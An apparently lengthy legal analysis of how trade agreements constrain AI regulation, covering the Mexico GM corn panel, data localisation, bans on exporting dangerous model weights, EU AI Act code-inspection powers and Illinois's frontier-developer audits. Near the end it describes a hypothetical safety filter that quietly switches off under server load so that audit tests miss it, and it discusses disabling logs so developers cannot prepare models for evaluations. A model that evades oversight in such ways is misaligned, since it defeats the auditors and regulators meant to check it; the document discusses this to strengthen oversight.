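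*Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity* (Treat, 2025), an analysis for the same institute, called the decision overwhelmingly negative. The institute's main factual complaint is that the panel adopted the American view that ordinary hybrids are as dangerous to native corn as modified varieties are. The panel could have been more generous to Mexico, as the Appellate Body was to the EU in the seal products case, when it let the EU ban one cruel practice while tolerating others.

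The two decisions can be reconciled, though. The EU was responding to public feeling about seals, and people may care more about some animals than others. Mexico was trying to preserve a physical resource, and the same damage would be just as harmful if it came from another source. A government with a moral objection to one kind of AI might therefore have more freedom to single it out than a government trying to prevent a measurable harm.

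### Mexico repealed its restrictions and changed its constitution

Mexico's Economy Ministry disagreed with the ruling but said the government would respect it, according to Opportimes, a Mexican business news site. The ministry noted that Mexico had won an earlier USMCA case, on rules for cars. Reuters reported that by the end of February 2025 Mexico had repealed its import restrictions on genetically modified corn for people, livestock and industry.

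Unlike the United States after the gambling case, Mexico had much to fear from retaliation. It also had reason to protect a dispute system it had used successfully.

Mexico's new president, Claudia Sheinbaum, then pursued part of the same policy through a constitutional amendment. Both houses of Congress approved it by two-thirds majorities, and more than 17 state legislatures agreed, according to LatinNews' *Mexico bans planting of genetically modified corn* (2025). The official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación, published the amendment on 17 March 2025 as *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2025), and it took effect the next day.

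Under the new Article 4, farmers in Mexico may not grow genetically modified corn. Any other use must be evaluated to ensure it does not threaten the country's biosecurity, health or "biocultural heritage", according to the translation in Mexico Daily Post's *The Mexican government publishes the decree banning genetically modified corn* (2025).

The amendment is much narrower than the one López Obrador proposed in February 2024, which would have banned modified corn for human consumption, possibly even in breakfast cereal. But a report published by APEDA, India's agency for agricultural exports, found it unclear whether the restrictions could extend to imported grain. Congress had 180 days to adapt other laws to the amendment.

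The planting ban does not stop American farmers from selling grain to Mexico, so the United States has less reason to challenge it than it had to challenge the decree. The requirement to evaluate other uses also fits the panel's ruling better than a ban without an assessment. But if Mexico used that requirement to block imports, the United States could bring a new case. Mexico could not defend the restriction by saying its constitution required it, because under general treaty law a country may not use its own law to excuse a breach.

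### What a precautionary AI law would need

USMCA has no equivalent of Chapter 9 for AI, so a government does not have to assess the risks of chatbots before regulating them. The American complaint would have to rest on a different obligation, such as the source-code clause or a commitment on services. Evidence of risk would matter mainly if the defending government later had to show under GATS Article XIV that its law was necessary.

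Suppose Canada banned chatbots from recommending doses of prescription medicines, and the ban broke a commitment on services. Canada would rely on the exception for life and health. If its only evidence were news stories about bad advice, it would repeat Mexico's mistake. A useful assessment would measure how often chatbots recommend a dangerous dose, how badly a patient could be hurt, and how many people ask for such advice. If Canada's health department had previously approved a similar product, the assessment should explain what had changed.

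To defend an AI law, Canada would not need to prove that a chatbot had already killed someone. The corn panel accepted that a government could aim for zero risk, and the Appellate Body's asbestos ruling allows a government to rely on a minority view held by qualified scientists. The corn panel objected mainly that Mexico had not analysed its evidence. This is encouraging for governments worried about the most capable AI models. Experts disagree about the danger, but a government can analyse an uncertain risk even if it cannot measure it precisely.

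An assessment that Canada finished after passing the law might still help. Chapter 9 requires a government to base its measure on an assessment, which suggests the assessment should come first. GATS Article XIV instead requires the law to be necessary, and a later study can be good evidence of that. But a panel might suspect that officials wrote the study to win the case, and would probably give more weight to one that lawmakers had used.

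The WTO's agreement on food-safety rules, which USMCA affirms, lets a government adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. GATS Article XIV has no such provision. Canada could still take a similar approach by giving its ban an expiry date and funding research in the meantime. This would make the ban easier to present as proportionate, though Canada would still have to show that it was necessary while it lasted.

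The hardest lesson for AI lawmakers may come from Mexico's failure to regulate ordinary hybrid corn, because new technologies often share their dangers with older ones. Mexico could, for example, ban AI companion apps for children, most of them American, because children become dependent on them. If it did nothing about Mexican mobile games that hold children's attention in similar ways, the United States would argue that the games do the same damage. Mexico would need evidence that the apps were worse, for example because children confide in them and stop talking to friends. The United States succeeded with this kind of argument in the gambling case by explaining why online betting carried risks that casinos did not.

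Mexico's natural resources defence is unavailable for digital trade, so it would not arise in an AI case. But the public morals exception is worded almost identically for goods and services, and a panel could easily borrow the corn panel's reasoning on it.

No later USMCA or CPTPP panel appears to have ruled on the general exceptions. The corn report does not bind panels in new disputes, and Canada could urge them not to follow it where it departs from WTO practice. But it is the only USMCA ruling a panel could consult on how the agreement treats a precautionary law.

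## Rules on where AI models and data may be stored or sent

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Next Generation*, an article by trade lawyers at White & Case, cites an estimate that 144 laws and rules requiring local data storage were in force in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2017. AI gives governments new reasons to adopt such rules. For example, a patient's scan has to be sent to wherever the model that reads it is running.

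### A Canadian rule for private clinics

Suppose Canada requires any AI system used in a private clinic to keep patient data and the model on Canadian servers. A Japanese company that reads X-rays from a data centre in Osaka would have to rent servers in Canada or leave the market. So would an American company that reads them from Virginia. Japan could complain under the CPTPP and the United States under USMCA.

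Both would easily show that the rule breaches the computing-facilities clause. USMCA defines a computing facility as a server or storage device "for processing or storing information for commercial use", which covers running a model as well as keeping records. If the rule stopped clinics from sending copies abroad, it would also breach the data-flow clause.

Canada might want to protect patients' privacy, especially from foreign governments, and to keep clinics running if a foreign service suddenly becomes unavailable.

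Both aims would almost certainly count as legitimate public policy objectives under the CPTPP. On privacy, Canada could also cite the computing-facilities article, which recognises that governments may have rules to protect "the security and confidentiality of communications".

The rule would also bind Canadian companies, so a Vancouver start-up that rents servers in Oregon would have to move its data to Canada. Canada is more likely to have trouble defending gaps in the rule's coverage. If public hospitals could still send the same scans to Osaka, Japan could argue, as the United States did about hybrid corn, that Canada was ignoring an identical danger.

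The hardest condition to meet is that the rule must restrict where servers are located no more than the aim requires. A backup copy of the model and records in Canada would probably be enough to protect continuity of care, so this aim cannot justify a ban on using foreign servers.

To protect privacy, Japan might propose encryption, which protects stored records, but a model normally has to process a scan unencrypted. Japan could also propose contracts that make companies responsible for the data wherever they send it. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* (Leblond, 2021) reports that Geist made a similar argument about a 2019 Canadian proposal to require patients' and customers' consent before their data left the country. Geist thought a panel might find the proposal too restrictive because Canadian privacy law had long relied on companies' accountability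 instead.

Canada could reply that no contract overrides a foreign court order. But this reply exposes a weakness in its own rule, because American law can compel an American cloud company to hand over data it controls even if the servers are in Toronto. Da Mota (2026) argues in *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die* that Canada cannot be autonomous if it relies on digital systems it neither owns nor controls. Canada would do better to emphasise enforcement. Its inspectors can enter a data centre in Toronto, preserve evidence and check that a company has deleted a record, but they have no such powers in Osaka.

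With good evidence on enforcement, Canada would probably win narrowly on patient records and on the requirement to run the model in Canada when it processes them. It would probably lose if the rule also barred the company from keeping other copies of the model abroad, since a model that was not trained on Canadian patients' data reveals nothing about them. That reasoning does not apply to a model trained on a clinic's records, because models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training data.

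Under USMCA, Canada would have to use the general exceptions. Its best defence is paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV, on enforcing other laws. Canada could cite a provision that forbids clinics from disclosing records without consent, and argue that local servers are necessary to enforce it.

The United States could find several alternatives in USMCA itself. In Article 19.8, the three governments recognised the importance of keeping restrictions on personal data "necessary and proportionate to the risks presented". They also accepted the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme for companies, as a valid way to transfer data while protecting it.

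The financial services chapter offers another model. It bans local-server requirements for financial companies, but gives a company that cannot provide data to regulators a chance to fix the problem, if necessary by moving the data (Cory, *USMCA Data and Digital Trade Provisions*). Canada removed two storage rules from its banking law to comply. The United States would argue that a system adequate for bank records is also adequate for X-rays.

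Canada could answer that a medical history, unlike a stolen card number, cannot be replaced, and that certifying a company does not protect records from foreign governments. These are reasonable points, but Canada would probably lose on necessity, because it would have to prove that regulator access and certification were inadequate, and its own rule would not fully keep American authorities out either.

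Canada could therefore win against Japan and lose against the United States over the same rule. In practice, it would have to write the rule to meet the stricter agreement. It could let clinics use foreign servers if the AI company deletes each scan after reading it, admits Canadian inspectors and reports any foreign demand for records. Because this version would not require Canadian servers, Canada could defend it under the exception for public policy objectives in USMCA's data-flow clause.

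### Sending the weights of a dangerous model abroad

Suppose an American company's laboratory in Toronto trains a model that can explain, step by step, how to make a virus deadlier. Suppose also that Canada forbids anyone to send the weights of such models abroad. The company wants to run the model on a cloud provider's servers in Virginia.

The data-flow clause protects transfers of "information", which neither the CPTPP nor USMCA defines. A panel would almost certainly treat model weights as information. Weights are data in any ordinary sense, and USMCA's definition of personal information describes it as "information, including data". Canada could argue that the drafters were thinking of business records, not a product that can do a scientist's work, but the clause contains no such limit. Treating weights as information would give a company more protection when it sends them abroad than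 when a regulator demands to see them, because the source-code clause probably does not cover weights.

Canada would aim to keep the model away from people who might use it to kill. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A panel would readily accept this aim as a legitimate public policy objective.

The obstacle under USMCA is footnote 5, which covers laws that disadvantage foreign suppliers by treating transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border". Canada's ban would let the company send the weights from Toronto to a poorly guarded server in Montreal but not to a well-guarded one in Virginia, so the Virginia cloud provider would lose a customer.

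Canada could argue that it objects to losing control of the weights, not to their crossing a border, because its inspectors and courts have no power in Virginia. This is its better argument, but the footnote concerns the basis on which a law distinguishes between transfers, and this law's only basis is whether they cross the border. Canada could also argue that the ban does not rest "solely" on the border because it depends on how dangerous a model is. That argument is weak, since the law would still treat two transfers of the same dangerous weights differently only because one of them left Canada. A panel would probably apply the footnote and refuse the exception.

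*More on Exceptions Language in Digital Trade Agreements* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2021) raises the question of whether the footnote excludes any measure that the exception's ordinary conditions would allow. The ban on exporting weights might be such a measure. A panel could decide that Canada's lack of power abroad justified the difference in treatment and that no milder rule would work, but the footnote does not allow for a justification.

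Canada could avoid this problem by writing the rule differently:

| Canada's rule | Does footnote 5 exclude it? | Likely result under USMCA's exception |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may send the weights out of Canada | Probably | Canada cannot use the exception |
| Nobody may send the weights to a country that refuses to cooperate with Canadian inspectors | Probably not, if the United States can qualify | Canada could win if it applies the same criteria to every country |
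| Nobody may move the weights to any data centre, Canadian or foreign, that fails a security standard | No | Canada has a good chance if the standard is suited to the danger |

Even the third rule would be hard to defend if Canada let developers publish the weights of equally dangerous models online. The rule would also achieve little if people could already download a similar model elsewhere.

The CPTPP has no equivalent of footnote 5, so if Japan complained, Canada could at least try to justify the outright ban. The security standard might not even breach the CPTPP, which requires governments to "allow" transfers. Under USMCA they may not "prohibit or restrict" transfers, which White & Case think arguably covers conditions short of a ban. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation* prefers USMCA's wording because that wording treats free data flows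 as the norm.

If the footnote excluded the outright ban, Canada could still invoke the general exception for life and health or the essential security exception. The three governments could also settle the matter by agreement. USMCA has no provisions that align its members' export controls, and ITIF wants to add them. If the three countries agreed on a list of dangerous models, they could let companies move those models' weights within North America while blocking transfers elsewhere.

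### Canada's sovereign cloud

A government does not need an exception if its rule falls outside the digital trade chapter. In August 2025 Shared Services Canada, which runs the federal government's computer systems, asked companies for information about a "sovereign cloud". Companies would process, transmit and store government data in Canada, and no one could use foreign law to access it without Canada's consent.

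Canada would plainly breach USMCA's computing-facilities clause if it imposed these terms on every private company. But according to ICPA, the plan probably falls under the exclusion for government procurement. The exclusion for government-held information appears to cover it too, so Canada would have no breach to justify. It would still have to check its government purchasing commitments in other agreements, especially if it wanted to reject American-owned suppliers.

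The United States would also be in an awkward position to complain. Cory describes an American government cloud, run by Amazon's AWS, that stores sensitive data in the United States and employs only US citizens. AWS has won Canadian government contracts too, because it has data centres in Canada, and it might lose this business if Canada excluded companies subject to foreign law.

Canada can also pay for domestic servers. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) reports that the federal government has proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada. Nichols's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) says the government wants to help smaller AI start-ups, which are being crowded out of the competition for computing power. Funding servers does not force anyone to use them,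 so it does not breach the computing-facilities clause. USMCA's rule on equal treatment of digital products also exempts subsidies, government-supported loans and guarantees. If Canadian servers became cheap enough, many clinics might choose AI services that run on them even if no law required it.

The exclusions are less certain for provinces. Leblond points out that the CPTPP excludes information held by a "Party", defined as a state or customs territory, which may not include a provincial government. He also argues that the procurement exclusion protects hospitals and universities only in Ontario and Quebec, because Canada's purchasing commitments leave out these institutions elsewhere. That reading seems too narrow, because the exclusion refers to government procurement in general, not only to purchases that Canada has opened to foreign bidders.

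Private clinics are a harder case because, although provinces pay for much of Canadians' health care, a clinic normally keeps records for its own patients and not on a government's behalf. Canada could change this by creating a public health-records service and letting AI companies use the data only on Canadian servers. Leblond notes that the exclusion could be valuable for governments that want to offer public data for AI training while keeping control of it. But if Canada declared that every clinic held its records for the government without creating the service, a panel would probably see this as an attempt to escape the treaty.

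ITIF wants to narrow the procurement exclusion. A government could require local storage only if it showed that this was necessary to protect classified, national-security or similarly sensitive information, and only if neither of the other two members objected. Canada would have good reason to refuse this proposal because it would give the United States a veto over Canada's sovereign cloud.

### Is the public policy objective exception too narrow or too broad?

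Leblond thinks the exception may be too narrow. He warns that Canada's commitments could make its future data protection policies ineffective, and would prefer a separate international body to set standards for data. American unions, quoted by White & Case, say such agreements create "a nearly absolute right to unfettered cross-border flows". The US government once had similar worries. Trew's *Digital trade, worker rights and privacy* recounts that in October 2023 it stopped supporting rules on data flows, server location and source code in WTO talks so that it could regulate technology, particularly AI. It has since returned to a harder line on foreign barriers. In September 2026, according to ICPA, USTR asked the public to report foreign barriers to data flows.

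The unions' description is hard to reconcile with an exception that accepts any legitimate public aim. Leblond also overstates the case when he writes that USMCA would force a government to let private companies store data in the other two countries even if the data is critical to national security. He overlooks the essential security exception, which applies to the whole agreement. Geist's doubt about privacy rules is better founded, because a panel could accept privacy as a legitimate aim and still find that a rule restricts transfers too much.

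The CPTPP does not define "legitimate public policy objective", and White & Case worry that governments could use the term to justify many kinds of restriction. *The Digital Decide* finds the same wording in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, and urges WTO negotiators to be clearer. Cory argues that how governments use and misuse exceptions matters more than the digital trade rules.

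These critics are right that the list of possible aims is open. But a government must also meet the exception's other conditions, and governments have usually failed similar tests at the WTO. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, has a much looser exception. According to the text in NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023), a government may take any measure "that it considers necessary" for a legitimate objective, and a footnote leaves it to that government to decide whether the measure is necessary. The government still may not discriminate arbitrarily. Under the CPTPP and USMCA, a panel decides whether the restriction goes too far.

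Cory's examples of misuse also involve other parts of USMCA. Mexico cited national security to defend a draft rule that would have required electronic-payment companies to use cloud providers in Mexico. Canadian and American storage rules for government data relied on the exclusions. Cory's strongest complaint is that the United States did not challenge Mexico, a problem that stricter wording would not have solved.

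Leblond's concern is most persuasive for USMCA. Canada would probably lose the clinic case under that agreement despite a serious privacy aim, and footnote 5 could defeat a ban on exporting dangerous model weights before a panel considered whether the ban was necessary. The footnote and the additional necessity requirement make USMCA's data-flow exception considerably narrower than the CPTPP's, although White & Case treat it as a copy. American technology companies seem fairly comfortable with USMCA's version. CCIA (2025) advised USTR to avoid changing Chapter 19 and proposed only a few additions.

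## The EU AI Act's powers to inspect code and models

The source-code clause may restrict a regulator that wants to look inside an AI system, and its exceptions are mostly narrower than those for data. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives authorities several powers to carry out such inspections. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are located. A British, Japanese or Singaporean company that objected to an inspection could therefore ask its own government to complain.

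### What the authorities may demand

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products with sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

National authorities inspect most high-risk systems. Under Article 74 of the Act, a company must give them full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system, as far as they need this for their work. They can obtain source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted testing, audits and checks of the company's documents or found them insufficient.

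The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. In either case, the Commission may demand access through an API (an interface that lets outside software send questions to the model) or by other means, "including source code". It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

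The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's code, its weights and the servers that host it, and for the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the inspectors do.

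The AI Office also supervises some finished products, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Office the same power over these products' code as a national authority has. The Office can make a simple request, which the company may refuse, or issue a formal decision, which it can enforce with fines.

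Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential and to request only strictly necessary data. Independent experts must meet the same standard and maintain security protocols. The Commission checks whether an expert had contracts with the developer or any other provider in the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to the choice of expert.

### Which powers apply now

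The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates for each part of the Act. The Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, but the power to obtain the code of high-risk systems has no practical use yet.

| Rule | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality duties | 2 August 2025 |
| Evaluation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
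| Code of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Code of high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 in practice |

Article 74 lets an authority ask for code only to check a system against the high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 74, but it did postpone those requirements because the technical standards were late. A system whose type is already on sale when the requirements take effect stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to show its code.

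### Is access after a sale a "condition" of selling?

Suppose that in January 2028 a company in Leeds launches a program that ranks job applicants, and sells it to German employers. The German authority hears that the program gives lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave. It tests the program with invented applications, but the results are mixed and the company's documents do not explain them. The authority then demands the source code, and the United Kingdom complains under its 2020 agreement with the EU.

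The EU might reply that the company had been selling the program for months without showing anyone its code, so access was never a condition of selling it. The CPTPP and USMCA would give this argument some support, because their source-code clauses forbid governments from requiring access "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of software.

Even under that wording, the argument would not always work. The phrase includes use as well as sale, and use continues after the sale. If a company must either open its code or take its product off the market, access is in effect a condition of staying on the market. A panel would probably look at what happens to a company that refuses. A threat to withdraw the product looks much more like a condition than a fine after a single refusal, which looks like ordinary law enforcement. Under the AI Act, authorities can fine companies and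 restrict or withdraw systems that break the rules. The Commission can also urgently block a general-purpose model if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

In any case, the EU–UK agreement does not contain the phrase. Under its clause, as quoted by Irion (2022) in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, a party "may not require the transfer of, or access to, source code". The EU would have to argue that the limit is implied. It could point to the clause's purpose, which Irion traces to complaints about governments that made foreign companies disclose commercial secrets in return for market access.

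That argument would probably fail. The CPTPP text was public well before the EU and the United Kingdom negotiated their agreement, so they could have copied its wording about conditions. Their clause also exempts orders by courts and competition authorities, which usually come after a product is on sale. If the clause covered only conditions for entering the market, it would hardly need that exception. The United Kingdom would probably establish a breach.

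Some high-risk AI systems cannot be sold until an outside body has assessed them. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which Irion analysed, would have let these bodies review source code. The final Act gives them access to the trained model and its parameters instead, and only after other means of assessment have failed. A panel would probably find that weights are not source code, in which case such a check would not breach the clause.

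### Documents, data and interfaces

The German authority's earlier steps should cause the EU less trouble, because test results and documents are not source code. But some scholars read "source code" much more broadly.

Irion argues that the source-code clause also protects APIs, because programmers write them in source code. On this reading, a government that made a company open an API to inspectors would need an exception even if the inspectors never saw the program's source code. Jones, Collins and six other academics, including Irion, call this reading reasonable in their evidence to a committee of the British House of Lords. They add that computer scientists have no settled definition of "source code", and that the term might even cover training data. They want future agreements to state that the clause does not cover APIs.

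If a panel accepted this argument, it could seriously hamper regulators, because inspectors need an API even for simple remote tests. But using an interface is different from reading the code behind it. A customer who withdraws money from a cash machine uses its software without gaining access to its source code. Training data is even further from the ordinary meaning of source code, since a set of old job applications does not instruct a computer to do anything. A panel would probably limit the clause to the program itself, though a sentence in the treaty saying so would be safer, as the paper argues.

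Irion is more persuasive about machine-generated code. She reads the ordinary meaning to include it, so a company would not lose the clause's protection just because an AI model had written its program.

### Do the clause's own exceptions help?

The German authority is neither a court nor a competition authority, so it would have to use the EU–UK clause's exception for online safety. It covers laws on "public safety with regard to users online", which does not naturally include unfair treatment of job applicants. A regulator investigating a chatbot that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves would have a much stronger case for using the exception.

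The simplest solution would be to involve a judge. If German law let the authority ask a court to order disclosure, the exception for courts would apply and the EU would not have to prove that access was necessary. Going to court would take longer, but few cases would require it because the Act already treats access to source code as a last resort.

Irion interprets these exceptions as covering only individual cases of enforcement or litigation. She concludes that laws requiring conformity assessments, certification or standard APIs would conflict with the clause, and that it leaves no room for scrutiny by academics, journalists or other independent experts. This is a fair criticism of the older EU agreements, but a law that conflicts with the clause could still be justified under the general exceptions. The EU–UK text expressly confirms that these apply to certification procedures. Irion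 accepts that the general exceptions might justify a law aimed at high risks, but doubts that they would justify a broader one.

### How the last-resort wording helps

If the German request fell outside the clause's own exceptions, the EU would have to rely on the general exceptions. Its best ground would be the enforcement of other laws, such as its ban on sex discrimination at work. It could also cite the Act's own rules on detecting bias in training data, since the Argentine tax case suggests that a rule and the power to enforce it may be in the same statute.

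The EU would then have to show that reading the code helps. Irion gives a good example from outside AI. When the United States investigated Volkswagen for cheating on diesel emissions tests, American academics found the section of code responsible. The cars had passed the official tests because the software detected when they were being tested, so more testing of the same kind would not have explained the problem.

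The United Kingdom could answer that AI is different because much of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, not from instructions that someone can read. That is often true of large language models, but a hiring program also contains ordinary code, which might deduct points for every gap in an applicant's career. An inspector could find that line in an afternoon, while tests might show only that some mothers scored badly.

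The next issue would be whether the EU had a less restrictive alternative. The United Kingdom would suggest testing the program or studying its documents. Article 74 already requires the authority to try those methods first or show that they are insufficient, so the EU would only have to argue that code access is needed when they fail. This makes Article 74 much easier to defend than a law requiring access to the code of every hiring program before sale.

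Jones and colleagues quote similar advice from Mitchell, Let and Tang, who say regulators should demand source code only in exceptional situations involving a high risk to public morals, public order, life or health. Article 74 follows most of this advice, although the high-risk systems it covers also include uses that threaten people's jobs or rights more than their lives.

The United Kingdom could still propose that inspectors read the code at the company's office in Leeds without taking a copy, which would reduce the risk of a leak. The EU could reply that Article 74 grants "access" and does not require the company to hand over a copy, so an authority can already agree to this. If the German authority had refused such an arrangement without a good reason, the United Kingdom would have a stronger complaint about that refusal than about the Act.

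A panel would also decide for itself whether access to the code was necessary, even though the Act uses that word. An authority that ran a couple of careless tests and declared them insufficient would not have shown that it needed the code. The authority should keep a record of what it tested, what it could not explain and what it expected to find in the code.

Finally, the EU would have to satisfy the chapeau. The Act applies to German and British companies alike, and nothing in Article 74 exempts small European firms from code requests. The United Kingdom might argue that dangerous software in a factory robot now escapes Article 74, because the Digital Omnibus moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main regime. But British robot makers benefit from this as much as German ones. The Commission must also add comparable safety requirements to the machinery rules, so the difference has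 a reason besides favouring a domestic industry.

The EU would probably win the hiring case. The main weakness in its defence would be expert disagreement about what inspectors need to see. Irion warns that the lack of international standards makes a defence riskier. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate about how much information auditors need, but argue that more access allows a more thorough assessment and that a poor audit can create false confidence. Because the EU has to prove necessity, it should gather evidence on this question before a dispute begins.

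### Why model evaluations are harder to defend

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are broader. The United Kingdom could challenge them only over British-owned software, which excludes most frontier developers' models. An American group's model might qualify if the group's London subsidiary owned the code.

Suppose a British company releases a model that seems able to break into hospital computer systems. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, warns the Commission. Without first testing the model through an API, the Commission demands the source code, the weights and the same access that the company's engineers have.

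The demand for weights probably does not breach the clause, so the dispute would concern the code. The online-safety exception fits poorly because the people in danger are hospital patients, not users of the model. The EU would therefore invoke the general exceptions for life and health and for public security, which the EU–UK agreement adds to the GATS list. A panel would readily accept the EU's aim.

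The EU would find it harder to show necessity. The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only if its requests for information have produced too little, but Article 92 sets no such condition for investigating systemic risk. The AI Office may first discuss the company's tests and safeguards with it, but does not have to. The United Kingdom could therefore propose an obvious alternative, in which the Commission tests the model through an API first, then examines the weights, and asks for the code only if serious doubts remain.

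The Commission can reasonably answer that its implementing regulation requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and that Article 78 limits requests to what is strictly necessary. An investigation may also be urgent. If a model can shut down a hospital, inspectors should not have to spend two months on tests they expect to be useless before they can examine its safeguards.

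These answers defend a careful request better than they defend the power as a whole. "Appropriate" is a looser standard than "necessary", and employee-level access could expose plans and tools that have nothing to do with hospitals. Turning off logs stops a company from learning the test questions and preparing its model for them, but it also makes it harder for the company to discover that someone has copied its code.

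A panel might be reluctant to condemn Article 92 just because officials could misuse it. The United Kingdom would have a better chance if it challenged a particular demand, especially if the Commission had asked for everything at once and could not explain why. The EU could remove much of this risk by publishing guidance that makes API access the normal starting point and requires written reasons for going further. An exception for emergencies would still let the Commission act quickly.

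### What changes for Japan and Singapore

A Japanese complaint would proceed much like a British one. The EU–Japan clause also lacks the phrase about conditions, but it has no exception for online safety, so the EU would have to use the general exceptions even to inspect a Japanese chatbot that encouraged self-harm. The EU should still be able to defend Article 74 under them, but it would face the same doubts about Article 92.

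Singapore would have a much weaker case, because its agreement with the EU does not require regulators to prove that they need the code. The German authority's request would fit easily within regulators' right to inspect the code.

An evaluation under Article 92 would probably fit too, since it is an examination by a public regulator under a law on AI safety. Singapore would have a weak argument that outside experts are not regulators, because the Commission makes the request and the experts work on its behalf under the same confidentiality duties. It would do better to claim that the safeguards had failed in practice, for example because an expert had stored the code on an insecure laptop.

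### Does the EU keep its right to regulate?

The Commission holds that its trade agreements preserve the right to regulate. Jones and colleagues describe the "right to regulate" article in the EU–UK agreement as an exception for the whole digital trade chapter. That probably overstates its effect, since such articles do not excuse a breach. Their own proposal supports this reading, because they suggest that the United Kingdom adopt a stronger version under which governments "shall uphold and respect" the right to regulate, including to address harms from AI.

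The history of the AI Act also complicates the Commission's position. Jones and colleagues, relying on a report by the EU news site Euractiv, write that the EU reduced its ambitions for the Act to make it consistent with the source-code clauses in its trade agreements. If so, the agreements influenced the law before any government complained. A narrower power to demand code is easier to defend and less likely to expose companies' secrets, but the EU may have given up some useful inspections to avoid a case it might have won.

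### Possible complaints at the WTO

The United States has no source-code clause to use against the EU, but it could complain about the AI Act under WTO rules. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examines the Act's bans on certain AI systems under two WTO agreements, the GATS and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which limits how governments regulate products. It finds potential for conflict with both, but does not cover the powers to inspect code and models.

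Such a conflict could arise under the GATS because the gambling ruling treated a ban as a quota of zero. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If an American company sold such a system as a service that the EU had promised to open to foreign suppliers, the United States might establish a breach. The EU would then have a strong defence under the public morals exception, partly because the ban exempts general image generators whose makers have taken reasonable precautions.

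## Illinois's independent audits of frontier developers

The EU relies mainly on public officials to inspect AI models. Illinois will instead make the largest developers hire private auditors, whom USMCA's source-code clause does not mention. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year.

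### What the auditors check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large bank could qualify.

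From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework. In the plan, the developer describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it controls the models it uses internally. The section also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in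 a single incident. The model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

The audits mainly test whether a developer keeps the promises in its own plan, so a developer with a demanding plan could fail while one with an unambitious plan passes easily.

In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but must explain why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, so Illinois officials may never see some of what the auditor saw.

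A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Could an auditor demand source code?

The Act does not mention source code, but it entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which is broad enough to include code if the auditor cannot check a promise without it.

Documents will usually be enough for the audit. For example, if a developer has promised that senior staff will review safety tests before each release, the auditor can read the test records and the minutes of the review meeting. The Act does not mention interviews or tests of the model, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and few auditors would approve a company's controls without questioning the people who run them.

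Code matters more when the promise concerns how software behaves. Suppose a developer has promised a filter that blocks questions about making dangerous viruses. The auditor tries 10,000 such questions and the filter stops them all. But the code may turn the filter off when the servers are busy. An auditor who tested only at quiet times would miss this, but could find it by reading the code.

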